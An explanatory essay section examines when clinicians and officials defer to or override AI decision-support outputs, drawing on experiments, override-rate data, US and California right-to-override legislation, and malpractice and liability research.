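To tell whether people gave up their own judgement, researchers have to record it before those people see the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw an answer from CORA, a language model that cites passages from guidelines and textbooks, and judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer. They could then keep or change their first answer.

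Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent over 736 decisions. The table covers the decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| | Physician wrong at first, CORA right | Physician right at first, CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 171 | 48 |
| Physician ended with the right answer | 110 (64.3%) | 31 (64.6%) |
| The same, when a citation seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
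| The same, when no citation seemed to | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases (about 35 percent) where CORA was wrong. This is probably the most direct figure available for how often wrong AI advice leads professionals to give up a correct judgement, but it comes from very few decisions.

The physicians also failed to take CORA's correct answer 61 times. They ended up right in 141 of the 219 disagreements in the table, and would have been right in 171 if they had always adopted CORA's answer. So the same physicians deferred too much in some cases but too little overall. A hospital that looked only for excessive deference would miss the larger loss of accuracy.

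Whether physicians gave up a correct answer seems to have depended on the citations. When they thought a passage supported CORA's wrong answer, they gave up their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought no passage did. However, Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, so a third factor, such as the question's difficulty, could have affected both how physicians rated the passages and whether they changed their answers. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the overall gain may come from having a second try.

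The physicians' reasons for switching matter for autonomy. A physician who changes her answer because a textbook passage seems to support the new one is acting on a reason. It is a bad reason, since no passage could establish a wrong answer, but she hasn't submitted to anyone. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, her understanding was faulty, but she was still free from control.

Other trials also find doctors ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with access to a language model and 74 percent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access gained very little of the improvement it could have provided.

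Advice may also matter less in a working clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. A statistical classifier could hardly tell their notes from those of doctors who worked without it. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's output. That seems too strong, because copying PreA would also have left the notes much the same if it mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

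### A nurse who argues for the AI's dose

The doctors in all these experiments dealt only with a screen, whereas Adam Hart, in Nevada, had a charge nurse telling him to follow the alert. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment a little like Hart's situation, run in a mock intensive-care ward in London with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the bedside nurse.

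Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they prescribed fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure, saw the doses an AI recommended, and prescribed again. They then said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers had invented all the recommendations. Four of the six were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme under- or overdoses. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with 93 percent of the safe and unsafe labels, according to a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*.

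The doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92 percent for the unsafe ones, but that includes doctors who only asked for a senior opinion. The doctors did much better than the radiologists, perhaps because an extreme dose is easier to spot than a wrong mammogram rating.

After one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept their decision. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop the unsafe dose but then let it through. Some doctors had already accepted the dose, so the nurse could not have persuaded them to accept it. If 83 percent had first chosen to stop it, the rate across all the unsafe cases, the nurse persuaded 2 out of about 32.

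Two doctors are too small a sample to estimate how often this happens in hospitals. The pressure was also mild. A bedside nurse has no power to discipline a doctor, whereas the charge nurse was directing Hart's work. There was no time limit, and no patient could die. Festor and colleagues recorded what the doctors decided but not what they went on believing. The two juniors may have found the nurse's arguments convincing, or they may have given way while still thinking the dose was dangerous. They would resemble Beebe only in the second case.

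The simulation suggests that being able to consult a colleague is one protection against such pressure, because the doctor doesn't have to resist a recommendation alone. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 percent of cases and senior doctors in 28 percent. Requests rose from 40 percent before doctors saw any recommendation to 57 percent after they saw an unsafe one.

Doctors in the London simulation also stopped some safe recommendations. A third of the simulation's recommendations were unsafe, a rate no hospital would accept. If 50 in every 1,000 were unsafe and doctors stopped the same proportions of safe and unsafe recommendations as in the simulation, they would stop about 42 unsafe ones and about 276 safe ones, so only 13 percent of their interventions would be needed. Managers might conclude from this record that staff overrode the system far too often and start to discourage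 overrides, although overrides had caught most of the dangerous doses.

### How free people feel

Other researchers have asked people how much control they feel they have. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people watched videos of a delivery drone in trouble and had up to seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing. Everyone saw six actions, but for some participants a simulated AI had greyed out two, four or five of them. In the nine scored rounds, the action that would save the drone was always available, so participants with a single option only had to click it.

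People with one option naturally made the best decisions, but they felt less autonomous than everyone else and found the task less meaningful than people with two or six options. The difference in felt autonomy was small after the first round. By the fifth, people with two options rated their autonomy about a point higher on a seven-point scale than people with one. Having four or six options instead of two made no significant difference.

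This is worrying for anyone who wants to judge a workplace by how free its staff feel. In the drone study, a second option made people feel freer, even though all it added was a chance to crash the drone. A hospital could presumably make staff feel freer in a similar way, by adding an override button that they would be unwise to press. The study also measured only how bound people felt. Its participants were untrained online volunteers who took part for about 40 minutes, so it can't show how a nurse would feel after a year of mandatory alerts.

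Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also decided more accurately. Faas and colleagues take this as a reason to consider motivation when designing AI for work. But the causation could easily be reversed, since people who can see the right answer are likely to feel more in control.

Explanations may slightly reduce the feeling of autonomy. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave 557 business students a series of management decisions with an AI recommendation for each. Students who saw six to eight bullet points of reasoning rated their autonomy at 3.73 out of 5, and those who saw a brief statement rated it at 3.84. The gap is tiny, and it disappeared when the students rated at the end how autonomous they felt working with AI in general. Hiding a system's reasons on this evidence would be a mistake, because people who know the reasons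 for a recommendation are better placed to reject it, even if they feel slightly less autonomous.

People will also give up control if the results are good enough. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) reports three experiments in which 841 participants compared human and algorithmic decision-makers in financial and romantic settings. The researchers varied how much say each option left the participant and how good the results would be. Both affected participants' preferences, by amounts that depended on the setting. This fits Raz's view that some decisions are better made oneself, even badly, though survey preferences can't establish which decisions those are.

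### Do people distrust algorithms?

Schaap and Bosse review a large body of work on "algorithm aversion," the reluctance to use algorithms even when they do better than people. This work seems to conflict with the studies of automation bias. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Later researchers found that people were reluctant to let machines make moral decisions, or worried that medical AI would overlook what was unique about them. If this reluctance were general, compulsion would be the obvious explanation whenever staff accepted nearly everything a system produced.

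Aversion to algorithms doesn't seem to be general. Schaap and Bosse found little sign of a default aversion in their own experiments, and they cite others in which people relied readily on algorithms when they hadn't seen the algorithms make mistakes, when the results were better, or when they could adjust the output. In one study, people's stated preference for human advice did not predict whether they used the advice they got.

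Much of the conflict between these findings may come from what participants saw first. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and the London doctors' first recommendation was always safe, in both cases to build trust. Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail. Hospital staff fall in between, and their experience depends on whether anyone tells them how cases turned out. A nurse who often sees negative blood tests after sepsis alerts has good reason to become sceptical, whereas a caseworker who never learns what happened to the people he classified gets no chance to. Compliance by a sceptical nurse is therefore better evidence of pressure than compliance by someone who has seen only successes.

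### What clinicians say about pressure

For *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 clinicians in England's West Midlands, most of them general practitioners, about a planned tool for choosing treatments. Sixteen insisted that an experienced clinician and an informed patient must oversee any decision the tool advised. One doctor dreaded the day when "we become the servants of an AI." Three worried about the legal consequences of not following a recommendation, but two thought an AI's output could help them justify a decision later.

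These two views are similar, because if an AI's agreement protects a doctor in court, its disagreement puts her at legal risk, and she has a reason to follow it either way. But only a few of the 20 raised the law in this way, and 18 had little or no experience of AI in health care, so they were describing what they expected to happen.

Some expected to defer without any pressure. One general practitioner said he would assume the tool had gone through proper checks and would not double-check it, because doing so would "do away with the value of it." A tool saves much less time if the doctor repeats its work, so a busy clinician can have a sensible reason for accepting its output without checking it.

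For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 German doctors training in general practice. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, mostly free chatbots on their own devices. Fourteen said that the decision stayed with the doctor. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. Seven saw a risk that doctors would accept plausible answers uncritically, and three admitted that AI had strongly influenced them or nearly done so.

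People are poor judges of what has influenced them, so three may well be an underestimate. Seven trainees thought general practitioners were especially exposed because their work is broad and they lack colleagues to consult. One called them "lone wolves" and said the temptation to accept an answer was considerably higher when there was nobody to discuss it with. This agrees with the London simulation, where junior doctors often asked for help. The trainees' employers did not require them to use these chatbots, so the pressure from isolation did not come from a rule, and a right to override the output would not remove it.

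Some members of the public also expect doctors to feel legal pressure to follow AI. Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, surveyed 497 people in Germany in 2023 about an AI system for emergency doctors who advise ambulance crews remotely. In written answers, some respondents feared that doctors would have to justify any departure from the AI and would follow it to protect themselves. The respondents were potential patients, so their answers are evidence of patients' worries, not of what emergency doctors do.

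### Override rates in public offices

Governments have sometimes counted how often officials change a system's output. In 2014 Poland began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help a job centre could offer them. Caseworkers could change a profile, and did so in 0.58 percent of cases, according to figures publicised by the Polish digital-rights organisation Panoptykon. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished the profiling the following year.

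Spain's VioGén system, which dates from 2007, rates the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner or former partner will be attacked again. Police officers fill in a questionnaire, and the rating affects how much protection she gets. Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's rating in about 95 percent of cases. Officers could raise a rating but not lower it, so the 95 percent includes any cases where an officer thought the rating was too high. The figure predates VioGén 2, a revised system that Spain introduced in 2025.

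Critics often cite such figures as proof that human oversight is a fiction. They may be right about these systems, but the figures alone don't prove it. An override rate is the product of two other rates:

*share of cases overridden = share in which staff disagree × share of disagreements they act on*

The Polish figure of 0.58 percent doesn't show how often caseworkers accepted profiles they disagreed with. If they disagreed with 1 profile in 10, they acted on only about 6 percent of their disagreements, and something stopped them the rest of the time. If they disagreed with only 1 in 170, they acted on every disagreement. The Spanish figure is ambiguous in the same way.

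A low override rate can therefore have several explanations. The system may be accurate, giving staff good reason to defer to it. Staff might have reached the same answers on their own, including the same wrong ones. They may not check the output, or they may check it, disagree and be afraid to say so. Only in the last case does anyone accept output against their own judgement because of a threat. A wrong output can be equally harmful to the unemployed person or the woman seeking protection in all of these cases, but the remedies are different.

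A high override rate is also weak evidence that people feel free to reject AI output. The London doctors stopped 29 percent of safe recommendations when doing so had no consequences for them. Nurses on a ward might override often in trivial cases but never when a mistake could end their careers.

### How to tell fear from agreement

Researchers could separate these explanations by recording what a person thought before seeing the output and what she privately thinks after acting on it, since an override rate measures neither.

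| Why staff accept the output | View before seeing it | Private view afterwards | What would make them override more |
|---|---|---|---|
| They reached the same answer | Same as the output | Same as the output | Outputs they would not have reached themselves |
| They trust an accurate system | Often different | Moves towards the output | News that the system has got worse |
| They don't look | Often none | None until someone asks | More time, or a prompt to check |
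| They fear the consequences | Different | Still different | An end to the penalty |

The most important addition is recording physicians' private views afterwards. Chanda and colleagues recorded a view beforehand and a final answer, which is enough to show that physicians switched. The researchers did not need to ask whether physicians believed the new answer, because nothing would happen to anyone who kept the old one. On a ward that penalises physicians for keeping their original answer, the decision they record may differ from what they believe, and a researcher would need to count how often that happens.

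An experiment should then vary the possible causes independently and at random. Some participants would get correct output and others incorrect output for the same case. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing each output with evidence that supports it, evidence that only concerns the same topic, evidence that contradicts it, or no evidence. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a similar recommendation to test people with AI that performs well, moderately and badly. Neither proposal tests the effect of pressure. To do that, researchers would have to let some participants override the AI freely, while others needed a supervisor's approval or faced a reprimand for being wrong. If people with the same private views accepted more output under the threat of a reprimand, the increase would measure the effect of fear. Varying the time available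 would similarly measure the effect of workload.

Such an experiment should show one group the output straight away, because asking for an opinion first may make people think harder or defend what they have said. Nurses who fear discipline won't confide in a researcher who reports to their manager, so someone outside the hospital would have to collect the answers. Researchers also can't ethically plant dangerous errors in real patients' records. A hospital that planned to drop its penalties could do so on a few randomly chosen wards first and compare the override rates and confidential answers there with those on the other wards.

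The London simulation already has most of what is needed to measure how often doctors accept a recommendation against their own judgement. It recorded their prescriptions before and after the recommendation, mixed safe doses with unsafe ones, and brought in a nurse to argue. Festor's team could repeat it with a senior consultant in place of the nurse, and tell half of the doctors that the head of the unit would require them to justify any refusal. Afterwards, the team could ask each doctor in confidence which dose they would have wanted.

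## Does a right to override free the professional who disagrees?

A nurse with a legal right to override an AI system can reject its output without losing her job. But she may still lose a lawsuit if she is wrong, and the right is of little use if she can't tell when the system has made a mistake. American legislators have focused mainly on punishment by employers. Two bills, one federal and one Californian, would have forbidden employers to punish health workers for overriding AI, but neither has become law.

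### The federal bill

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The bill would require employers that use clinical decision support to adopt a policy on overrides. Health professionals acting within their scope of practice could override an output "in a timely manner" whenever they judged it appropriate for the patient. An employer could not respond with dismissal, discipline, a worse schedule or a bad performance review. A worker could sue or complain to the Department of Labor, which could fine the employer up to $76,987 per violation.

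Employers would also have to tell staff that they may override the system, and train them in how and when to do it. If UC Davis described its rules correctly, this duty would have helped Melissa Beebe more than the ban on retaliation, because she already had more freedom than she thought.

The bill is less clear about protocols. It defines an override as a decision contrary to the system's output, but a sepsis alert is only a prediction, and the instruction to draw blood comes from the hospital. A hospital could therefore argue that it had disciplined a nurse for breaking its protocol, and that she was always free to disagree with the prediction. She could reply that the bill also forbids employers from substituting AI outputs for a professional's independent judgement, which is what a protocol does if an alert triggers it automatically. Her argument seems stronger, but a court might have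 to settle the question.

### California's bill

According to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026), California's AB 2575 failed its first vote in the state Senate on 28 August 2026, when 18 of the 40 senators voted for it and 10 against. The Senate agreed to reconsider the bill and then passed it. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* says that hospital corporations, health plans and technology groups had lobbied for months to weaken or defeat it.

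Legislators amended the bill repeatedly. The comparison below, with the federal bill, uses the version of 18 June from the California Legislature's *Health care services* (2026).

| | Right to Override Act | AB 2575, June 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Health professionals, including those who decide coverage for insurers | Workers providing direct patient care |
| What employers may not do | Take adverse action because of an override | Retaliate "based solely on" an override, or on reliance on an output |
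| What staff can learn | Their right to override, with training | How the system works and its known limitations, on request |
| Who hears complaints of retaliation | Department of Labor and federal courts | California's Labor Commissioner |
| Records of one person's overrides | Employers may not share them, with exceptions for patients and legal proceedings | No rule |
| Malpractice | No protection for someone who overrides | Hospitals and developers may not argue that a worker's failure to override ends their own liability |

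The word "solely" would have made the Californian protection much weaker. A hospital that punished a nurse partly for an override and partly for late paperwork could say that the override was not the only reason. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the federal bill borrows its burden of proof from a law protecting aviation whistleblowers. Under that law, a worker has to show only that the protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the worker anyway.

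AB 2575 was broader in that it also protected reliance on an output. A nurse who followed an alert that her manager thought was obviously false would have had the same protection as one who rejected it.

The Californian bill also lost its best remedy for mistaken beliefs. An earlier version, summarised in the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), required employers to notify staff that they were authorised to override. By June the bill no longer required this notice, and staff could get information about a system only by asking for it. After further amendments in August, LegiScan's summary of the bill no longer included the disclosure section.

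### The veto and the law that California kept

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. In his veto message, he objected that the ban on retaliation would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions of clinical standards beyond the office's expertise (Azra Bihorac, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, Nonalgorithmic, 2026). He did not discuss the clause about hospitals' and developers' liability in the message, so his view of it is unknown.

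The objection has some force. The June version still required workers to meet the applicable standard of care, so a hospital accused of retaliation could answer that it had punished a nurse because her override was careless. The commissioner, whose office mostly handles matters such as unpaid wages, would then have to decide whether it was. But legislators could have addressed the objection by having the commissioner refer clinical questions to the state's nursing or medical board.

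The federal bill partly avoids the problem, because its standard is what the professional judged appropriate. Labor officials would mainly have to establish that she made her own judgement within her scope of practice. They would need to assess less of the medicine, but the bill would also protect sincere but bad judgement. A hospital might be unable to discipline a nurse who repeatedly and sincerely overrode correct sepsis alerts, and would then have to retrain her or report her to the licensing board.

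Newsom signed a related bill, AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed providers retain independent professional judgement when clinical decision support output informs care. The law also bars AI from independently performing functions reserved for licensed professionals, as Nonalgorithmic reports, and extends California's medical confidentiality law to health care chatbots.

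The unions were broadly pleased with the governor. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that the governor signed seven of their nine AI bills. Nicolle Pillion answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, and her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. She called the result "a big win for us" despite the vetoes. The nurses' union was more critical. In a statement carried by Targeted News Service, it said the veto of AB 2575 gave hospital corporations "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI.

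That goes too far. The veto did not change employers' existing powers, and a hospital that punished every override would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve independent judgement. But a duty on hospitals to preserve judgement is much vaguer than a ban on punishing a nurse for using it. In Joel Feinberg's terms, AB 1979 recognises a right to self-government at work, and AB 2575 would have given a nurse somewhere to complain when her employer ignored that right.

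### Blame for following and blame for refusing

Neither bill would have protected a professional who overrode a correct output and harmed a patient. The federal bill explicitly gives no protection against malpractice claims. This seems right, since the patient did not agree to bear the harm that might result from the nurse's freedom to override. But it means that malpractice law will still influence her decisions after her employer stops threatening her.

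In general, a professional commits malpractice if she fails to give the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have given, and the failure injures the patient. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) applied this rule to AI in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. They considered whether the AI recommended standard or unusual care, whether it was right, and whether the doctor followed it. A doctor was likely to be liable in only two of the eight combinations:

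- the AI correctly recommended standard care, and the doctor rejected it;
- the AI wrongly recommended unusual care, and the doctor followed it.

A doctor who gave standard care was legally safe even if the AI had correctly recommended something else and the patient was harmed as a result. On this analysis, the law therefore encourages doctors to give standard care rather than follow the AI. Overriding the AI is legally risky when it recommends what most doctors would have done anyway.

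That could change if using the machine becomes part of standard care. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), the lawyers Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau argue that existing malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use it. Once researchers have shown that a system diagnoses better than doctors, a reasonable doctor will use it. At first, doctors and machines may do best together because they make different mistakes. As the machines improve, a doctor who overrules one will find it harder to defend herself. Hospitals will also have less reason to pay for her opinion, and eventually the machine may diagnose alone.

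Froomkin and his co-authors think this could make medicine worse. If machines produce most of the diagnoses in medical databases, later systems will learn from the output of earlier ones, and doctors may be unable to audit or understand the results. They therefore want to change the standard of care to require meaningful participation by physicians.

American courts usually let the medical profession set its own standards, which would slow this process down. But they sometimes impose a stricter standard before the profession adopts it. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington state held ophthalmologists liable for not giving a 32-year-old woman a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. A court could take the same view of a cheap and accurate AI system.

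The argument's weaker step is from using a machine to obeying it. A better average record is a good reason to consult a system, but it doesn't show that every departure from its advice is negligent, because a doctor may have information about the patient that the system lacks. A sensible court would ask why the doctor disagreed. Adam Hart had an excellent reason for refusing to give fluids, since he had seen a dialysis catheter. The legal pressure would fall mostly on people whose doubts, some of them sound, are hard to put into words.

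### What mock jurors think

Jurors may reason differently from legal scholars. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system advised a doctor on treatment and the patient came to harm. The system recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

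When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she accepted it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect her in the same way. This differs from Price, Gerke and Cohen's analysis, in which standard care was the safe choice whatever the AI advised. If real jurors think like these participants, agreeing with an AI can help a doctor, but she can't count on standard care to protect her when she overrides the AI.

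Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a more familiar kind of override in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants read about a radiologist being sued by a patient for missing an abnormality on a scan. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, about 56 percent sided with the patient if the radiologist had used no AI. The share was 50 percent if an AI had also missed the bleed, and about 73 percent if the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The pattern was the same when the abnormality was cancer.

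Evidence that the AI found the abnormality therefore helps the patient's lawyer much more than evidence that the AI missed it helps the radiologist. Telling participants how often the system raised false alarms made them more lenient towards a radiologist who had overruled it, at least in the brain-bleed case. This supports publishing error rates, since a juror who hears only that the AI was right may not realise how often it is wrong.

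In both experiments, every patient in the stories was harmed, so participants never saw the needless biopsies that a radiologist avoids by rejecting false alarms. Most juries won't see them either, because patients sue over missed disease but rarely over a procedure they did not have. A radiologist who wants to stay out of court therefore has a reason to accept a flag she thinks is false, even if nobody at her hospital would object to an override. However, the participants assigned blame after reading a short story, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together.

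### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different danger, in which the power to override makes a person responsible for failures she could hardly have prevented. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, but this protects the technology and the company behind it.

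One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water, and early accounts put much of the blame on them. They had the authority to act correctly but were relying on misleading instruments.

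Operators sometimes deserve blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety culture and weak supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors saw no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish's idea is compatible with the driver's guilt. It draws attention to how readily people can stop looking for other causes once they find a human failure, especially when the human's job was to catch the machine's mistakes.

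AB 2575 addressed this problem. In American law, a later event can be a "superseding cause," which relieves whoever committed an earlier wrong of responsibility for the injury. Suppose a developer sells a faulty model, it recommends a dangerous dose, and a nurse gives the dose without noticing the error. The developer might argue that her failure to override was a superseding cause and that it therefore owes the patient nothing. The June version of the bill would have barred this defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system.

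The bill still let defendants present evidence about other people's share of the fault. If a jury found the developer 80 percent responsible and the nurse 20 percent, the nurse's share would remain, but it would not cancel the developer's. The clause would probably have mattered more for developers than for hospitals in cases like this one, because employers are generally already liable for their employees' negligence at work.

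Without such a clause, a law that preserves professional judgement can make it easier to blame the professional. Once AB 1979 is in force, a hospital or developer could point out that the judgement was legally the clinician's. Nonalgorithmic adds that saying the clinician retains judgement does not settle what happens when she has to resist a system that her institution bought and encouraged everyone to use. If she had no time to check the output and no information about its reliability, the law leaves her responsible for a judgement she had little chance to make.

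### What makes an override usable

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) examine what a professional needs besides permission to override. They focus on domain-specific autonomy, a person's capacity to govern her own actions within an area of skill, such as radiology or teaching. Rubel and colleagues would call this a form of local autonomy. Buijsman and colleagues divide domain-specific autonomy into skilled competence and the authentic formation of values, and argue that decision-support systems can damage both without anyone restricting what the professional may do.

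Skilled people rely on signs that a system is failing, so their competence suffers immediately when it gives no reliable ones. A nurse learns that a blood-pressure cuff gives implausible readings when it is the wrong size, but an AI system may produce a wrong score in the same format as a right one. Its user can reject any output, but if she can't tell which ones to doubt, she must either accept them all or reject some more or less at random.

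Competence can also decline without practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports signs of this at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced an AI that detects polyps, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 percent of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4 percent before. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. If the AI was the cause, the doctors were still free to disagree with it but had become less able to judge when they should.

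Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez worry that a system can change what a professional cares about without her noticing. Every recommendation depends on some view of which outcomes matter and how much. If a model ranks cancer treatments by expected survival, a doctor who uses it every day may gradually come to treat survival as the main aim and give less weight to whether patients can still work or live at home. She would then have little urge to override the model, because her values would have moved towards the ones built into it.

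A doctor's values can change without her losing autonomy. If she sees several patients die of sepsis, she may become more cautious, and she may be right to. On this view, her autonomy depends on whether the new value is authentically hers. John Christman's test is whether she would feel alienated from it on reflection. A doctor who learned caution at the bedside probably would not, but one who picked up her priorities from the order of items on a screen might. This worry about values is much harder to test than the one about competence, and *Autonomy by Design* supports it with philosophical argument and cases, not an experiment.

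One of the three kinds of remedy the paper proposes is to specify the system's role carefully, so that people know which part of the decision it handles. A hospital might use a model to set the order in which a nurse examines patients and leave the choice of tests to her. This limits the damage from a bad score and keeps her practising the skill she needs to spot one.

Another is to build in "defeaters," a term from the theory of knowledge for information that gives someone reason to stop trusting a belief. A sepsis alert might come with a warning that the model performed poorly on people with leukemia, or that half the patient's data was missing. The traffic light that Qazi and colleagues tested works this way. California's SB 503, which Newsom also signed, will require developers to give hospitals documents on how they evaluated a system and what its limitations are, according to Reed Smith.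 Such a document could have confirmed Beebe's suspicion about leukemia, but only if someone had passed it to the ward and she had had time to read it.

The remaining proposal is to support reflective practice, in which professionals regularly consider how they use the system and how it may be affecting their judgement and values. A department could meet every month to discuss cases in which staff disagreed with the system, including those where they gave in. The federal bill would require a committee that meets every quarter and has at least as many ordinary staff as managers, and its meetings could be used for this.

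### Deciding before the AI does

Designers can also make people form an opinion before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar methods in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment in which 199 people chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide first and could then revise their answer. Others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or click a button to see it. These groups accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who simply saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation.

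People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefits went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Staff on a busy ward might therefore dislike such a prompt, and those most inclined to accept every recommendation might benefit least from it.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested the method on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first did not make them slower.

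The method seems to strengthen people's attachment to their own answers more than their ability to recognise the AI's mistakes. It still has some value for autonomy, because a radiologist who has written down an opinion knows when she is giving it up. But a hospital that adopted the method to improve accuracy might be disappointed, and it would be sensible to also indicate which outputs to doubt.

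People can sometimes catch a system's errors without any such design if they have good information of their own. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff saw a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a report. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if an override required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, which suggests that access to independent evidence can matter more than how easy it is to override.

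### When easier overrides make decisions worse

Critics of a right to override can reply that many overrides are mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better. Similarly, when the dermatology physicians whom Chanda and colleagues tested disagreed with the AI, they would have been right more often if they had always adopted its answer.

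An obstacle to overriding can therefore improve decisions if it discourages people with only a vague doubt. Suppose nurses need a doctor's approval to override, and they make 100 overrides a year, of which 70 are right. The hospital drops the requirement, and overrides rise to 300, of which 130 are right. Only 60 of the extra 200 are right. If every mistake is equally harmful, overrides prevented 40 more mistakes than they caused under the old rule (70 minus 30), but they cause 40 more than they prevent without it (170 minus 130).

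But mistakes are seldom equally harmful. The new rule is still better for patients if wrongly following the system does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as wrongly overriding it (140 divided by 60). This could easily be true of giving rapid fluids to a woman with failing kidneys, but probably not of ordering a blood test for sepsis. A hospital could reasonably let a nurse refuse the fluids on her own authority but ask her to phone a doctor before she skips the test. The phone call would limit her autonomy, but much less than a reprimand would, if the doctor answers and listens.

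The bail study also suggests that a single rule for everyone is crude, because a few people override very well. Finding them requires records of individual overrides and their results, which the U.S. Senate bill would restrict. Employers could review how an AI system performs, but could not share override data that identifies a particular professional. The ban would protect nurses from managers who would use the data to punish them, but it may also prevent a hospital from learning which nurses' overrides it should trust. Because the ban has an exception for malpractice cases, a patient's lawyer might obtain a record that the nurse's supervisor could not share.

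A hospital could avoid much of this conflict by privately giving each nurse a record of the alerts she rejected and what happened to those patients. She would learn whether her doubts were usually right, and for which kinds of patient. Nurses with good records could then choose to show them when asking for more freedom to override alerts.

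## What happens to a patient's consent when the clinician follows an AI?

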